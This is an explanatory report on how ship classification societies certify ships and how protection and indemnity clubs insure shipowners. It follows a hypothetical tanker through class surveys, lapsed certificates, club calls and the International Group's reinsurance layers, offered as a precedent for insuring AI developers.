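# Ship classification societies and protection and indemnity clubs as a precedent for insuring AI developers

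## Who certifies ships, who insures them and who inspects them in port?

A classification society writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against them and certifies the ones that comply. A protection and indemnity club (usually just "club") is a mutual insurer that shipowners own together. It covers what they owe to others when their ships pollute a coast or injure someone. Both are private, yet a merchant ship can hardly trade without them, because insurers, governments and ports look for a society's certificate and proof of insurance before they accept a ship.

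Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would create a similar arrangement for AI developers, whose insurance would depend on a safety certificate from a private body. Shipping provides a long record for comparison. Classification began in London in 1760, and its failures include the oil tankers Erika and Prestige, which held certificates from leading societies when they broke up off France in 1999 and off Spain in 2002.

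### One tanker and the parties around it

Suppose a company in Piraeus owns a fifteen-year-old oil tanker registered in Liberia and is sending it to Rotterdam with crude oil for an oil company. Seven parties have a stake in the condition of the hull.

The owner wants the ship to earn income, which it can't do while it is in a repair yard. The oil company is the charterer, which means it hires the ship. It wants its cargo to arrive and does not want to be associated with a spill. The hull insurer, usually a group of commercial underwriters, covers damage to the ship and its loss, and wants to collect more in premiums than it pays in claims. The club covers the owner's liabilities to others. Its members pay for one another's claims, so each has some reason to care how the others maintain their ships.

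Liberia is the flag state, the country whose safety law the tanker must meet wherever it sails. It has a duty to supervise the ship, and it earns fees from owners who register there. The Netherlands is the port state. It wants to keep dangerous ships out of its waters, and its inspectors can board a foreign ship in Rotterdam and detain it. The classification society wants fees for its surveys and a reputation that makes its certificates worth buying.

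These parties differ a good deal in what they know about the ship.

| Party | What it knows of the ship's condition | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The most: its crew and managers see the ship every day | The charterer |
| Classification society | What its surveyors found at the last survey, and what the owner has reported since | The owner, or the shipyard during building |
| Hull insurer | The ship's class, its claims record and what the owner discloses | The owner |
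| Club | Much the same, with some inspections of its own | Its members, the shipowners |
| Flag state | Largely what the society reports to it | The owner, in registration fees and taxes |
| Port state | The certificates on board and what its inspectors see during a call | Mostly the public purse |
| Charterer | The ship's class and, for many oil companies, the results of their own inspections | The buyers of its cargo |

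Most of the parties below the owner in this table depend on the society for what they know about the ship. *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), a leaflet from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), lists flag states, port inspectors, underwriters, financiers, charterers and seafarers among those who rely on "class", the trade's word for the status of a ship that a society certifies as meeting its rules. The society in turn depends on the owner. According to IACS's general guide, *Classification societies* (2022), classification works only if the owner acts in good faith and reports damage between surveys.

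### The society's two jobs

Classification proper is a private service. For a new ship, the society checks the design plans against its rules, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the makers of the steel, engine and castings, and attends the sea trials. If the ship meets the rules, the society issues a certificate of class, which the ship keeps by passing regular surveys. The rules cover hull strength and essential machinery, such as propulsion, steering and electrical power. They generally leave out the number and qualifications of the crew, and much else about how the owner runs the ship.

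IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) describes a classification society's certificate as confirmation that the ship complied with the society's rules at the time of the survey. It says the certificate does not guarantee safety or seaworthiness, because the society has no control over how the owner mans, operates and maintains the ship between surveys.

Classification societies carry out statutory certification on behalf of governments. States agree safety and pollution rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and each flag state must ensure that its ships comply. The conventions allow flag states to delegate the surveys to a "recognised organisation", which is usually a classification society. IACS's *Classification Societies* (2011), an earlier and fuller edition of the guide, explains that many do so because they lack the technical experience,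 staff or worldwide presence to do the surveys themselves. In this role the society answers to the flag state. In most cases it can order repairs, and it can withdraw the government's certificate if the owner does not carry them out.

Okere (2007) separates the two jobs by their contracts in a doctoral thesis, *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*. A classification society has private contracts with shipowners and shipyards, and public ones with flag states. For example, the Danish Maritime Authority engaged seven societies in a single public agreement in 2005.

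On board the tanker, the two jobs are harder to tell apart. The main safety convention, SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea), requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society or equally strict national standards. A class survey of the hull can therefore also serve as the government's survey. IACS members generally decline statutory work on ships they do not class, except for safety-management and security certificates. So an owner who chooses a society for class has usually also chosen the government's inspector, from among the societies the flag state has authorised, and normally pays for both. Okere reports that a couple of maritime states have suggested limiting societies to one of the two roles, to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest.

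### What a surveyor checks, and when

A certificate of class runs for five years. The dates that matter are its anniversaries, and IACS gives the timetable in some detail.

- The annual survey must take place within three months either side of each anniversary. If the anniversary falls on 15 April, the owner has from 16 January to 15 July. The surveyor makes a general examination of hull, machinery and equipment and watches some tests, which takes from a few hours to a few days.
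- The intermediate survey falls about half way through the cycle, between three months before the second anniversary and three months after the third. It goes further into the structure, and the requirements tighten with the ship's age. The fifteen-year-old tanker must go into dry dock at this point so that the surveyor can examine the outside of the hull.
- The special survey, also called the class renewal survey, comes every five years and can last several weeks. The owner may start it at the fourth annual survey and spread the work out. In exceptional circumstances the society can allow up to three months more.

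Boilers and the propeller shaft have separate examination schedules. The outside of the ship's bottom needs two examinations in each five-year period, no more than 36 months apart.

Much of an old tanker's special survey concerns the thickness of its steel. Seawater corrodes the plates and the frames behind them, and a plate that has lost too much metal can buckle or crack under loads it could once bear. An ultrasonic gauge measures the thickness without cutting the plate, by timing the echo of a sound pulse from the far side. The surveyor compares the readings with the loss of metal that the society's rules allow, and also looks for fractures, deformation and grooving.

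If damage and wastage beyond the limits affect the ship's strength or watertightness, the owner must repair the steel promptly and thoroughly. For lesser damage, or after a temporary repair, the surveyor can impose a condition of class, which requires the owner to complete a repair or further check by a set date for the ship to keep its class. Some IACS publications call this a "recommendation", which makes it sound more optional than it is.

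According to IACS, a class surveyor may go on board only once in twelve months and cannot be expected to scrutinise the whole structure on that visit. The surveyor examines a sample, guided by experience of where corrosion and stress tend to be worst on ships of that type and age. A large tanker has a great many tanks and frames, so the findings depend a good deal on where the surveyor chooses to look.

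A ship's class is suspended automatically if the owner misses the last date for an annual or intermediate survey, or lets the special survey lapse. If a condition of class is overdue, the society must decide whether to suspend class. It can also agree to postpone the deadline for a condition before that deadline arrives. After six months of suspension, the society withdraws class. It informs the owner and the flag state of each suspension or withdrawal, and tells underwriters if they ask.

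### How the bill passed from underwriters to owners

The society originally had different clients. In the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, London underwriters, who took on part of a voyage's risk in return for a premium, met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house because it had good shipping news. Bulletins at Lloyd's described ships, but Okere notes that nobody surveyed the ships regularly.

In 1760 the underwriters formed a committee to deal with this. Its earliest surviving register covers the years 1764 to 1766. It graded each ship's hull A, E, I, O or U, from best to worst, and its equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment letters, and "A1" became the mark of a ship in the highest class. An underwriter could look up a ship's grades and set the premium accordingly. Okere concludes that underwriters were the societies' first clients, so at this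 stage the people who commissioned the grades also used them.

Shipowners cared about those grades because a poor one meant a higher premium. From about 1800 until 1833 the two sides published competing registers, the underwriters' Green Book and the owners' Red Book, and both came close to bankruptcy. They merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, under a general committee of merchants, shipowners and underwriters. That year the new body published rules for construction and survey. It also began to employ its own surveyors to do work previously done by retired sea captains. According to a memorandum of 1834, the committee had chosen the new surveyors for their "talent, integrity, and firmness".

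It is unclear exactly when owners began to pay for classification. The IACS guide covers these years but doesn't mention fees. Owners probably began to pay because the work changed, though this is inference. A publisher can sell a register to underwriters, but they can easily borrow each other's copies. Approving plans and carrying out surveys year after year is a service to a particular ship. Its owner is the easiest party to charge because the owner applies for the service, can let a surveyor aboard and loses business without the certificate.

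Societies also dropped the grades, with some exceptions. Today a ship is either in class or out of it, depending on whether it meets the society's rules. Societies offer voluntary extra notations to owners who want to show that a ship exceeds the standard in some respect.

Other countries copied the London model, and insurers often led the effort. Bureau Veritas started in Antwerp in 1828 and moved to Paris four years later. Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, dates from 1864 and grew out of common construction rules that Norwegian insurance societies had adopted in the late 1850s.

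### IACS

Seven of the leading societies formed IACS in 1968, and a year later the IMO gave it consultative status. IACS agrees minimum technical requirements, which members write into their own rules and may exceed. It also runs a quality scheme that every member must comply with, but it does not class ships itself.

IACS lists twelve members in its review of 2024: the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), Bureau Veritas, China Classification Society, Croatian Register of Shipping, DNV, Indian Register of Shipping, Korean Register, Lloyd's Register, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (ClassNK), Polish Register of Shipping, RINA of Italy and Türk Loydu of Turkey. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping is absent because IACS withdrew its membership in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The following year's review still listed twelve members, according to *IACS 2025 Annual Review published*, a notice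 from IIMS, a professional institute for marine surveyors.

IACS's members class over 90% of the world's merchant tonnage, by its own figure. Tonnage measures size, so the members' share of the number of ships could be quite different. More than 50 classification societies operate outside the association.

### The certificate's buyer and its users

IACS requires its member societies to be independent. A society must not be controlled by, or have interests in, shipowners, shipbuilders or anyone else who makes, equips, repairs or operates ships for a living. IACS also describes a society as having "no commercial interests" in ship ownership, ship operation or insurance. This may well be right about who owns whom, but a society depends on fees from the owners and shipyards whose ships it judges. The underwriters, port inspectors and charterers who act on its certificates do not hire it and cannot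 dismiss it.

The societies also compete for those owners. ABS has overtaken DNV as the largest society by gross tonnage in service, according to Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025). ABS's *Annual Review 2025* advertises the society's leading share of new orders among both shipowners and shipbuilders. Societies have to win business from both groups, and a surveyor who insists on replacing a hundred tonnes of steel gives the society's own client a large repair bill.

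Classification societies have a reason not to be too lenient. Owners want a certificate largely for its effect on other people, and judges in several cases that Okere reviews held that the point of obtaining one was a lower insurance premium. A certificate that no underwriter believed would be worth little, so if a society passed every ship, its certificates would eventually lose their value to owners. This restrains societies only if underwriters and others who rely on certificates can tell a strict society from a lax one before ships sink.

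The move from grades to a single pass mark made it harder for underwriters to tell ships apart. In the 1770s, an underwriter could see that one hull was graded A and another E. Two modern tankers may hold the same class from the same society even if one is comfortably within the limits on wastage and the other only just inside them. The surveyor's findings and any conditions of class would help to separate them, but outsiders have to go through the shipowner to get these. In its 2011 guide, IACS advises that an outsider who wants to know what a particular condition of class means must also ask the society through the shipowner.

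## How does a lapsed certificate cost a ship its insurance and its access to ports?

A class certificate matters because insurers, flag states, ports and charterers each require a ship to be in class. No single authority stops a ship that has lost its class, but the owner can lose insurance, registration, port access and charters at different times, and some of them without anyone noticing.

### Class in the insurance contracts

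Clubs write the classification condition broadly. Rule 8 of the London P&I Club's *The Protecting and Indemnity (P&I) Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* (2026) requires every ship to be "fully classed throughout the Ship's period of entry" with a society the club approves. The owner must also report damage promptly to the society, meet all its requirements by its deadlines, and keep the flag state's certificates valid. An owner who plans to change societies must give the club 30 days' notice.

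If an owner breaks any of these requirements, "there shall be no recovery" for liabilities that arise during the breach, unless the club's Members' Committee decides otherwise. The breach need not have caused the liability. For example, if an owner is late with a repair to a ballast tank and a dock worker falls from a ladder, the wording of the rule allows the club to refuse the claim even though the tank had nothing to do with the fall. The committee's discretion may make the rule much milder in practice.

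Charterers who insure with the club get easier terms. They can recover even if the owner failed to report damage or missed a repair date, presumably because they don't control reporting or repairs. They still need the ship to be in class.

Other clubs have similar rules. In Britannia P&I's *P&I (Class 3)* (the "class" in that title is a category of insurance), each member warrants that the ship will stay fully classed and that the member will "fully and timely comply" with the classification society's requirements. The club's board may waive the warranty for a period.

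Hull insurers also have an interest in a ship's class. *Navigating a Risk-Filled Sea* (Shapiro, 2020), a law article, describes class as typically a requirement for underwriting and, under standard hull clauses, a condition of continued cover. The 1995 edition of the London market's Institute Time Clauses for hulls requires the owner to maintain class and meet the society's seaworthiness requirements on time. If the owner fails, the underwriters' liability ends from the date of the breach or, if the ship is then at sea, from its arrival at the next port. Cover also ends if the society suspends or withdraws class, if a periodic survey becomes overdue without an extension, or if the owner changes society. The underwriters can agree to continue cover.

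A merchant who insures cargo under a standing policy often doesn't know in advance which ships will carry it, so the *Institute Classification Clause* limits the agreed premium rates to cargo on ships of a certain standard. In general the ship must hold class with an IACS member, though a ship in its own country's coastal trade can use a national society instead. If the ship doesn't qualify, the merchant must tell the underwriters promptly and agree new terms, and "the right to cover is dependent upon compliance" with that duty. If the ship meets the class requirement but is over a set age, the merchant keeps the cover and pays an additional premium. The age limit is usually fifteen years, but it is ten for bulk carriers and up to thirty for some types, such as container ships.

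### The flag and the state's certificate of insurance

An owner needs class to register a ship. Registries such as Liberia's ask for confirmation of class from a society they have authorised, and usually for proof of liability insurance too.

It is less clear what happens to the flag state's safety certificates when class lapses later. Under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019, revised again in November 2024), the society must tell the owner and the flag state in writing that certain statutory certificates are "implicitly invalidated". Under IACS's 2011 guide, the flag state decides, and it "generally" invalidates the certificates for construction and equipment. *Possible Statuses of the Vessel*, a notice from the Croatian society CRS, requires the society to agree every step on statutory matters with the flag state in advance. Practice probably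 varies with the agreement between flag state and society, so a lapse in class may not always invalidate the certificates automatically.

Compulsory insurance ties the club's cover to port access. Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1992, the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must hold insurance against pollution claims, and the ship must carry a certificate from a state, normally its flag state, confirming this insurance. The state issues the certificate based on a "blue card", a club's written confirmation of cover. Countries that have joined the convention must not let their own tankers trade without the certificate. They must also require foreign tankers to be insured if they carry such cargoes into or out of their ports.

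Later conventions created similar certificates to cover fuel pollution from ships above 1,000 gross tonnage and wreck removal for ships of 300 gross tonnage or more. European Union law separately requires ships of 300 gross tonnage or more to carry proof of insurance for maritime claims in general. A member state can expel a ship that lacks it.

On paper, a tanker that loses its class then loses its club cover, its blue card, its state certificate and finally its access to ports. The later steps are slow, because the pollution convention protects victims from sudden gaps in cover. Unless it reaches its expiry date, insurance that qualifies under the convention can end only after the state has had at least three months' notice. People who suffer pollution damage can also sue the insurer directly. The insurer can then rely on the owner's wilful misconduct, and on the limits and defences that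 the convention gives the owner, but not on the owner's breach of the policy.

A club that could refuse a tanker owner's claim because of a missed repair may still have to pay the fishermen whose coast the oil has reached. The London club's rules provide for direct liability under a certificate or convention. The club would then have to try to get its money back from the owner. This is good for the fishermen, but it also means the tanker can keep showing port officials a valid certificate of insurance for months after its owner has lost the right to recover from the club.

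### How port inspectors choose ships

Inspectors cannot board every ship that calls at a port. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most coastal European states, inspectors use a risk profile to help choose which ships to board. The Memorandum's 2011 scheme gives a ship points for the following.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
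| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the Memorandum's black list | 1 or 2 |
| Recognised organisation with a low or very low performance record | 1 |
| Managing company with a low or very low performance record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

Five points make a ship high-risk, and inspectors then check it every five or six months, compared with about once a year for a standard-risk ship. The society's record depends on how often inspectors have detained ships for defects they attribute to the society's work.

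The society's record adds at most one point, the same as the ship's age and half as much as its type or a poor managing company. An old tanker with a good flag and a good manager has three points. A poor record for its society raises the total to four, which is still standard-risk. The ship becomes high-risk if, for example, it also has two recent detentions.

The choice of society matters more to owners who want fewer inspections, because a low-risk ship can go two to three years between them. To qualify, a ship must have, among other things, a recognised organisation with a high performance rating and EU recognition, however well the ship is maintained. The low-risk criteria set no limit on age or type, so even an old tanker can qualify.

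### What insurers can see of class records

Insurers whose cover depends on a ship's class do not automatically see the classification society's file on the ship. IACS has a common procedure for releasing records, and Türk Loydu (2024), the Turkish member society, publishes its version. That version sets out access for most ships in one table and for newer tankers and bulk carriers, built to a later set of construction standards, in another.

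| Record | Flag state | Port inspectors | Clubs and hull underwriters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of class surveys | On request | On request | On request |
| Overdue surveys | Automatic, if the flag's agreement provides for it | On request | On request |
| Text of an overdue condition of class | On request | On request | On request |
| Text of a condition not yet overdue | On request | On request | With the owner's consent or a special policy clause |
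| Survey certificates and reports | On request | With the owner's or master's consent | With the owner's consent or a special policy clause |
| Transfer or withdrawal of class | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

A port inspector in Rotterdam can ask for the text of a condition of class that falls due next month. The ship's P&I club, which may have to pay to remove the wreck if the ship sinks, can see that text only if the owner consents or the policy has a suitable clause. Otherwise, the club can find out about a required repair only once it is overdue.

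Most insurers include a clause that gives them access to a ship's classification records. The London club may inspect any class records during the period of cover, and the owner must authorise the society to release them. Cefor's *Classification Society, Flag State and Port Authorities Disclosure Clause* (2013), drafted by the Nordic marine insurers' association, lets the insurer obtain directly "any information which the Insurer may deem necessary", as long as it notifies the owner. The Swedish Club says it needs its own clause to investigate accidents and prepare the member's defence, which suggests that at least some of these inspections happen after a casualty.

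The right to read a ship's file also does little good if insurers don't use it. According to Shapiro, fifteen to twenty underwriters commonly share one hull policy in London. Each carries a small part of the risk and may reasonably hope that the lead underwriter has checked the ship's records. Clubs carry more of the liability risk themselves, so they have more reason to check the records, and they send their own surveyors to some ships.

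### A missed repair date

Suppose the Piraeus company's tanker is now seventeen years old and has insurance on the terms described above. In March a surveyor finds wasted frames in a ballast tank. The surveyor accepts a temporary repair and imposes a condition of class that requires a permanent one by 30 June. The owner does not ask for a postponement. On 25 June the ship sails for Rotterdam with a full cargo.

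From 1 July the owner is automatically in breach of the club's rule, even though neither insurer has noticed or sent a letter. The tanker is still in class, but liabilities that arise that day are outside the club's cover unless the committee agrees to cover them. The hull underwriters' liability will end when the ship reaches its next port, assuming the frames affect its seaworthiness.

Class continues until the society decides to suspend it, because the owner has missed a repair date rather than a periodic survey. IACS's 2011 guide says that societies record survey dates and the like but do not systematically monitor them, so the society may be slow to notice the missed date. Between the missed date and any suspension, the society generally cannot confirm that the ship is in class if someone asks.

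Suppose the society suspends class on 8 July, while the tanker is still at sea. The suspension runs either from that day or from the deadline the owner missed, depending on the society's procedures. The society notifies the owner, Liberia and any underwriters who have asked, and publishes the suspension on its website and on Equasis, a public database of ships. Hull cover will now end when the tanker arrives, whether or not the frames affect seaworthiness, and again no one has to give notice.

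Liberia's response depends on its officials and on its agreement with the society. If the safety certificates are no longer valid, the tanker may not make an international voyage.

In Rotterdam, a ship can be detained only if an inspector goes aboard. If a ship's class has been suspended for safety reasons since its last inspection, the Paris scheme requires a new inspection regardless of the normal interval, but the suspension must first appear in the inspectors' database. If the inspector finds that a safety certificate is no longer valid, SOLAS requires the port state to keep the ship from sailing until it can safely go to sea or to a repair yard.

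The oil company that might have hired the tanker next decides for itself whether to take the ship. Under Shelltime 4, a standard contract for hiring tankers, the owner promises that the ship is in class with an IACS member, so a charterer has an obvious reason to check this before signing. If the company asks for the ship's class status in early July and learns that a condition is overdue, it can refuse the ship before the society has suspended its class.

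In August the owner repairs the frames, a surveyor verifies the work and the society reinstates class. Under the IACS procedure the ship still counts as "disclassed" from the date of suspension to the date of reinstatement, so the repair does not help the owner recover a claim that arose in between. If no claim arose and no inspector came aboard in that period, the owner may have lost nothing by repairing late.

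### A gate to cover, and only faintly a price

In all these contracts, class mainly determines whether a ship can get cover on the usual terms. A ship that is not in class with an acceptable society must negotiate or go without. Insurers also screen the societies themselves. Clubs approve a list of them, and Shapiro notes that underwriters consider a society's reputation when they decide whether to insure.

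It is less certain whether a ship's condition also affects its premium. Shapiro cites two textbooks that list seaworthiness among the factors in the rate. He also cites Elizabeth DeSombre's 2006 book, which reports that underwriters refused to charge less for ships classed by IACS members, and a 1920 finding that clubs did not typically vary their rates with survey results, though a finding that old is weak evidence about clubs today. Court rulings that treat a lower premium as the point of a certificate are consistent with class being a pass-or-fail condition. In *Sundance Cruises* (1993), for example, the American appeal court was comparing ships in class with ships out of it, not grading the ships within class.

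The owner's claims history has a much clearer effect on the premium. Shapiro points out that underwriters can get this history more easily than information about the ship's condition beyond its class. British and American insurers have had joint guidance that bases renewal rates on the previous three years of claims. Its exact terms were not public, and it is uncertain how uniformly insurers applied it.

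Claims history is an imperfect guide to a ship's condition. If two tankers have clean claims records, an owner who has spent heavily on new steel may pay much the same premium as one whose ship barely passes its surveys. Underwriters could use the survey reports to charge the two owners differently, but there is little evidence that they regularly do.

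## How do shipowners insure one another through protection and indemnity clubs?

Because the members of a club pay for one another's claims, the club has good reason to check a ship's condition itself instead of relying on the ship's certificate. Whether it does so depends on how it chooses and charges its members, and on how much of a large claim it can pass to others.

### From hull clubs to liability clubs

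The earliest shipowners' clubs insured hulls, not liabilities. About twenty existed around 1800, mostly in English ports, with eighty to a hundred members each, according to *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance* (Pearson and Doe, 2015). They typically turned away badly built ships, inspected the others every year and expelled members who did not finish repairs in time. At North and South Shields, on the Tyne, an owner also had to bear at least 30% of the loss if the ship sank. In 1809 the secretary of a London club estimated that cover cost his members about 5 guineas for every £100 insured, compared with 9 at Lloyd's for similar ships.

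These controls relied on local knowledge, and Pearson and Doe think they would have been less practical in larger organisations. Many clubs selected members less carefully. Watson (2016), in *150 Years of the London P&I Club*, a history published for that club, writes that new members all paid the same rate and that too many of them cared little about the condition of their ships.

This became a serious problem after 1824, when Parliament opened marine insurance to new companies. Owners of good ships could find better rates elsewhere. As they left, the remaining members were a worse risk on average and had to pay more, which gave the next-best owners a reason to leave too. Economists call this adverse selection. By the 1850s, some of the surviving clubs insured ships that nobody else would take and were known as "rust-bucket clubs".

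Meanwhile shipowners' liabilities were growing. In *De Vaux v Salvador* (1836), an English court held that an ordinary hull policy did not cover what an owner owed after a negligent collision. Underwriters then began to cover three-quarters of this liability and left the owner with the rest. An Act of 1846 let the relatives of people killed through negligence sue for damages, and an Act of 1847 let harbour authorities recover the cost of damage to docks. Neither Lloyd's underwriters nor the hull clubs covered these two liabilities, according to the Shipowners' P&I Club's *Our history*.

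Managers of hull clubs, whose better ships were leaving, saw an opportunity to offer "protection". The Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, now Britannia, dates from 1855. In the same year John Bagwell Holman, a Devon shipowner, started the Shipowners' Protection Association with 221 ships. The clubs added "indemnity" when they began to cover lost and damaged cargo after a court ruling. The Shipowners' Club dates that ruling to 1866 or earlier, while Pearson and Doe date it to 1870.

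It is harder to explain why mutual clubs, rather than companies, took this business. Pearson and Doe argue that the new liabilities do not fully explain this, and point to enterprising managers and the value of specialist knowledge and trust. The mutual form did not cure adverse selection, so a liability club that charged every owner the same rate could have declined as the hull clubs did.

### What members pay

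Members pay "calls" instead of a fixed premium. The policy year starts on 20 February, traditionally the date when the Baltic reopened after the winter ice. The club estimates its costs for the year and asks each member for an advance call. If claims are worse than expected, the club can demand a supplementary call, typically about three years later.

Suppose the Piraeus company pays an advance call of $300,000 for its tanker, and the club later levies a supplementary call of 10% for that year. The company owes another $30,000, even if its ship had no claims and even if it has since moved to another club. A departing owner can make a single payment, known as a release call, to end its liability for further calls on the years still open, except for the levy, described below, for an exceptionally large claim. It can give the club a bank guarantee instead.

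Members can also get money back. Under the Britannia P&I Club's *Renewal 2026/27* (2025), members who renewed in February 2026 received 8.5% of their net premium, about $15 million in total.

### A $500 million claim

Six British clubs agreed in 1899 to share their largest claims. Their arrangement grew into the International Group, whose twelve clubs now cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025) sets out the layers of cover for the policy year that began in February 2026.

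| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The owner's club (its "retention") |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through the pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly commercial reinsurers, under a contract the clubs buy together |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate joint contract |
| Above $3.35 billion | Members of all the clubs, through an "overspill" call |

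The clubs also own a reinsurance company in Bermuda, Hydra, in which each club has a separate account. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that Hydra reinsures the pool above $30 million, so this part of the cost stays with the clubs. The lowest layer of the clubs' joint reinsurance runs from $100 million to $750 million. The clubs place 72.5% of this layer on the open market, and Hydra pays the first $103.6 million of that share each year. Reinsurers under four private contracts take the other 27.5%.

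Suppose the Piraeus company's tanker breaks up off Rotterdam and the company owes $500 million for pollution and wreck removal. International conventions often let an owner limit its liability to less than this, but assume the company owes the full amount and this is the year's first claim above $100 million. Leaving aside the deductible, which is the first part of a claim and is paid by the owner, the bill divides as follows.

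| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The company's own club | $10 million |
| All the clubs directly | $20 million |
| All the clubs through Hydra's cover of the pool | $70 million |
| All the clubs through Hydra's annual deductible | $103.6 million |
| Reinsurers under the private contracts | $110 million |
| Reinsurers on the open market | $186.4 million |

The clubs, and so the shipowners who own them, bear $203.6 million, or about 41% of the claim. If another tanker caused a claim of the same size later that year, reinsurers would bear the full $400 million above the pool, because Hydra would already have paid its annual deductible.

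The formula for dividing pool claims gives some weight to a club's record. Under the terms described in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999), a club's share depended equally on its tonnage, its total calls and its claims. The clubs also adjusted that share according to whether the club had taken more out of the pool than it had put in. Between $20 million and $30 million, the club that brought the claim bore a 20% penalty.

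Owners pay for the joint reinsurance at a rate per gross ton that varies with the type of ship. For 2026/27 the rate for tankers carrying crude and other persistent oils is $0.5758, according to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025). The owner of a crude tanker of 60,000 gross tons therefore pays about $34,500, regardless of the ship's structural condition.

In the 1990s tanker owners paid much higher rates than other shipowners because tankers had caused about 80% of the claims large enough to reach the reinsurers. The tanker rate is now almost identical to the dry cargo rate of $0.5751. This suggests that tankers have become less risky relative to other ships, although the rates also depend on how the Group chooses to divide the cost.

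An overspill call is unlikely. The $1 billion of reinsurance beneath the overspill layer is there to protect members from one. On the 1999 terms, an owner would pay toward a call for any one claim at most 2.5% of a liability limit that a 1976 convention sets by the ship's tonnage. The overspill layer then started at $2 billion, and no claim had come near it. An oil spill alone could not reach it today, because the clubs' cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion per event, as the London P&I Club's *2026/27* (2026), a circular to members, confirms.

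### How clubs check their members

Today's clubs charge members different rates. Britannia and the London P&I Club, which insured the Prestige, both adjust each member's rates to its record and risk profile. For 2026/27, the London P&I Club also raised every deductible below $20,000 by at least $2,000. A higher deductible gives an owner a reason to prevent small accidents, such as injuries to dock workers and minor cargo damage, but makes little difference to the owner's interest in preventing a disaster.

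A ship can deteriorate while its claims record stays clean, so some clubs also gather their own information about ships and how they are managed. The Shipowners' Club says in *Renewal 2026/2027* that it will continue selective ship inspections and audits of members' management. The London club asks members to declare each year which of their ships have carried heavy fuel oil as cargo, as the Erika and the Prestige did.

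It is unclear when the liability clubs began regular condition surveys, or whether they did so because they distrusted the classification societies. Hull clubs were inspecting members' ships decades before 1834, when Lloyd's Register employed its own surveyors and the modern classification survey began. The Steamship Mutual, founded in 1909, had committee members examine ships themselves when a claim arose. Clubs would need inspections even if they trusted the classification societies completely, because they pay for injuries and accidents caused by poor crews and poor management, which classification rules largely leave out.

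A club can also refuse to insure a ship, though its managers have reasons not to refuse too often. Pearson and Doe's history of the Steamship Mutual is largely about managers looking for new members. In 1936 one of them, Sydney Crowe, insured large ships trading with Republican Spain for a friend who was a young and untried owner. The gamble succeeded and helped turn a small coastal club into an international one.

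### Rules against undercutting

The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) restricts price competition between clubs. Without such restrictions, an owner whose club raised its rate after a bad year could move to a cheaper one. The agreement's stated reason is that when any member of a mutual pays too little, the others have to pay too much.

A club that wants to insure a ship already insured by another club must first ask that club, the "holding club", for the owner's record, including everything that might materially affect an underwriter's view of the risk. The new club cannot accept the ship unless the owner consents to the disclosure.

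The rate a new club can charge depends on when the owner agrees to switch. If they sign a binding agreement by noon on 30 September, for cover from the following 20 February, the new club can charge any rate that is not "unreasonably low". After that deadline, it generally has to match the holding club's rate for the first year, unless a committee finds that rate unreasonably high. It can also charge less if it reports the lower rate promptly and nobody refers that rate to the committee. A free policy for some other risk counts as a discount.

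A club that breaks these rules loses most of its pooling rights for that ship for two years. It gets nothing from the ordinary pool, and the joint reinsurance pays only the part of a claim above $150 million, unless the clubs have set a different figure. If the Piraeus tanker had changed clubs on forbidden terms before it broke up, its new club would have to pay the first $150 million of the $500 million itself, which a small club might not survive.

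The agreement controls price much more closely than quality. A new club must see the owner's record, but the agreement sets no standard of inspection. An owner who pays the required rate can therefore move to a club that inspects less. If the ship's current club refuses to quote for it, the minimum rate no longer applies, and another club can insure the ship for less than the current club charged without losing its pooling rights.

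### The competition cases

Rules that stop insurers undercutting one another would normally be illegal under European competition law, and the European Commission has examined the clubs' rules three times. Its first inquiry began after the clubs notified it of their agreement in 1981, and Greek shipowners' organisations complained about the agreement in 1983. The clubs added the 30 September procedure to meet the Commission's objections, and in December 1985 the Commission exempted the agreement for ten years.

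The new procedure did little to increase competition. When the Commission objected again in 1997, it found that owners had completed only one move between clubs under the procedure, and that owners and clubs had since stopped using it. It also objected to the pool, because every club had to offer the same cover of about $18 billion when many owners wanted less. The clubs cut the common minimum to about $4.25 billion and let each club offer higher or lower cover on its own.

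In April 1999 the Commission accepted the pool as necessary. London brokers and reinsurers had told it that a club with 30% of the world's tonnage could get about $1.5 billion of cover and one with 45% about $2 billion, but that cover above $3 billion required more than half. Only one group of insurers could therefore offer cover at that level, so the clubs were not suppressing a competitor by joining together.

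The quotation rules restricted competition, but the Commission exempted them as well. According to a summary by Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission accepted that clubs could not share claims properly without some restraint on the portion of the rate that pays for claims. The clubs had to lift the restraint on the portion that pays for administration and publish their expenses so that owners could compare them. This exemption ran until February 2009, and FreightWaves' *EC Publishes P&I Clubs’ Exemption Ruling* adds that the Group had to report every year on whether the pool was still necessary.

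The Commission opened another inquiry on its own initiative in August 2010. It covered the quotation rules, release calls and commercial insurers' access to the clubs' reinsurance, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review by the European Commission*. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012), a press release of 1 August, announced that the Commission had closed the case after finding the evidence inconclusive. This left the rules in place without declaring them lawful. The clubs later amended the agreement, and the 2023 version lets an owner ask the committee to rule that its old club's rate is unreasonably high.

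### Does sharing losses make clubs careless?

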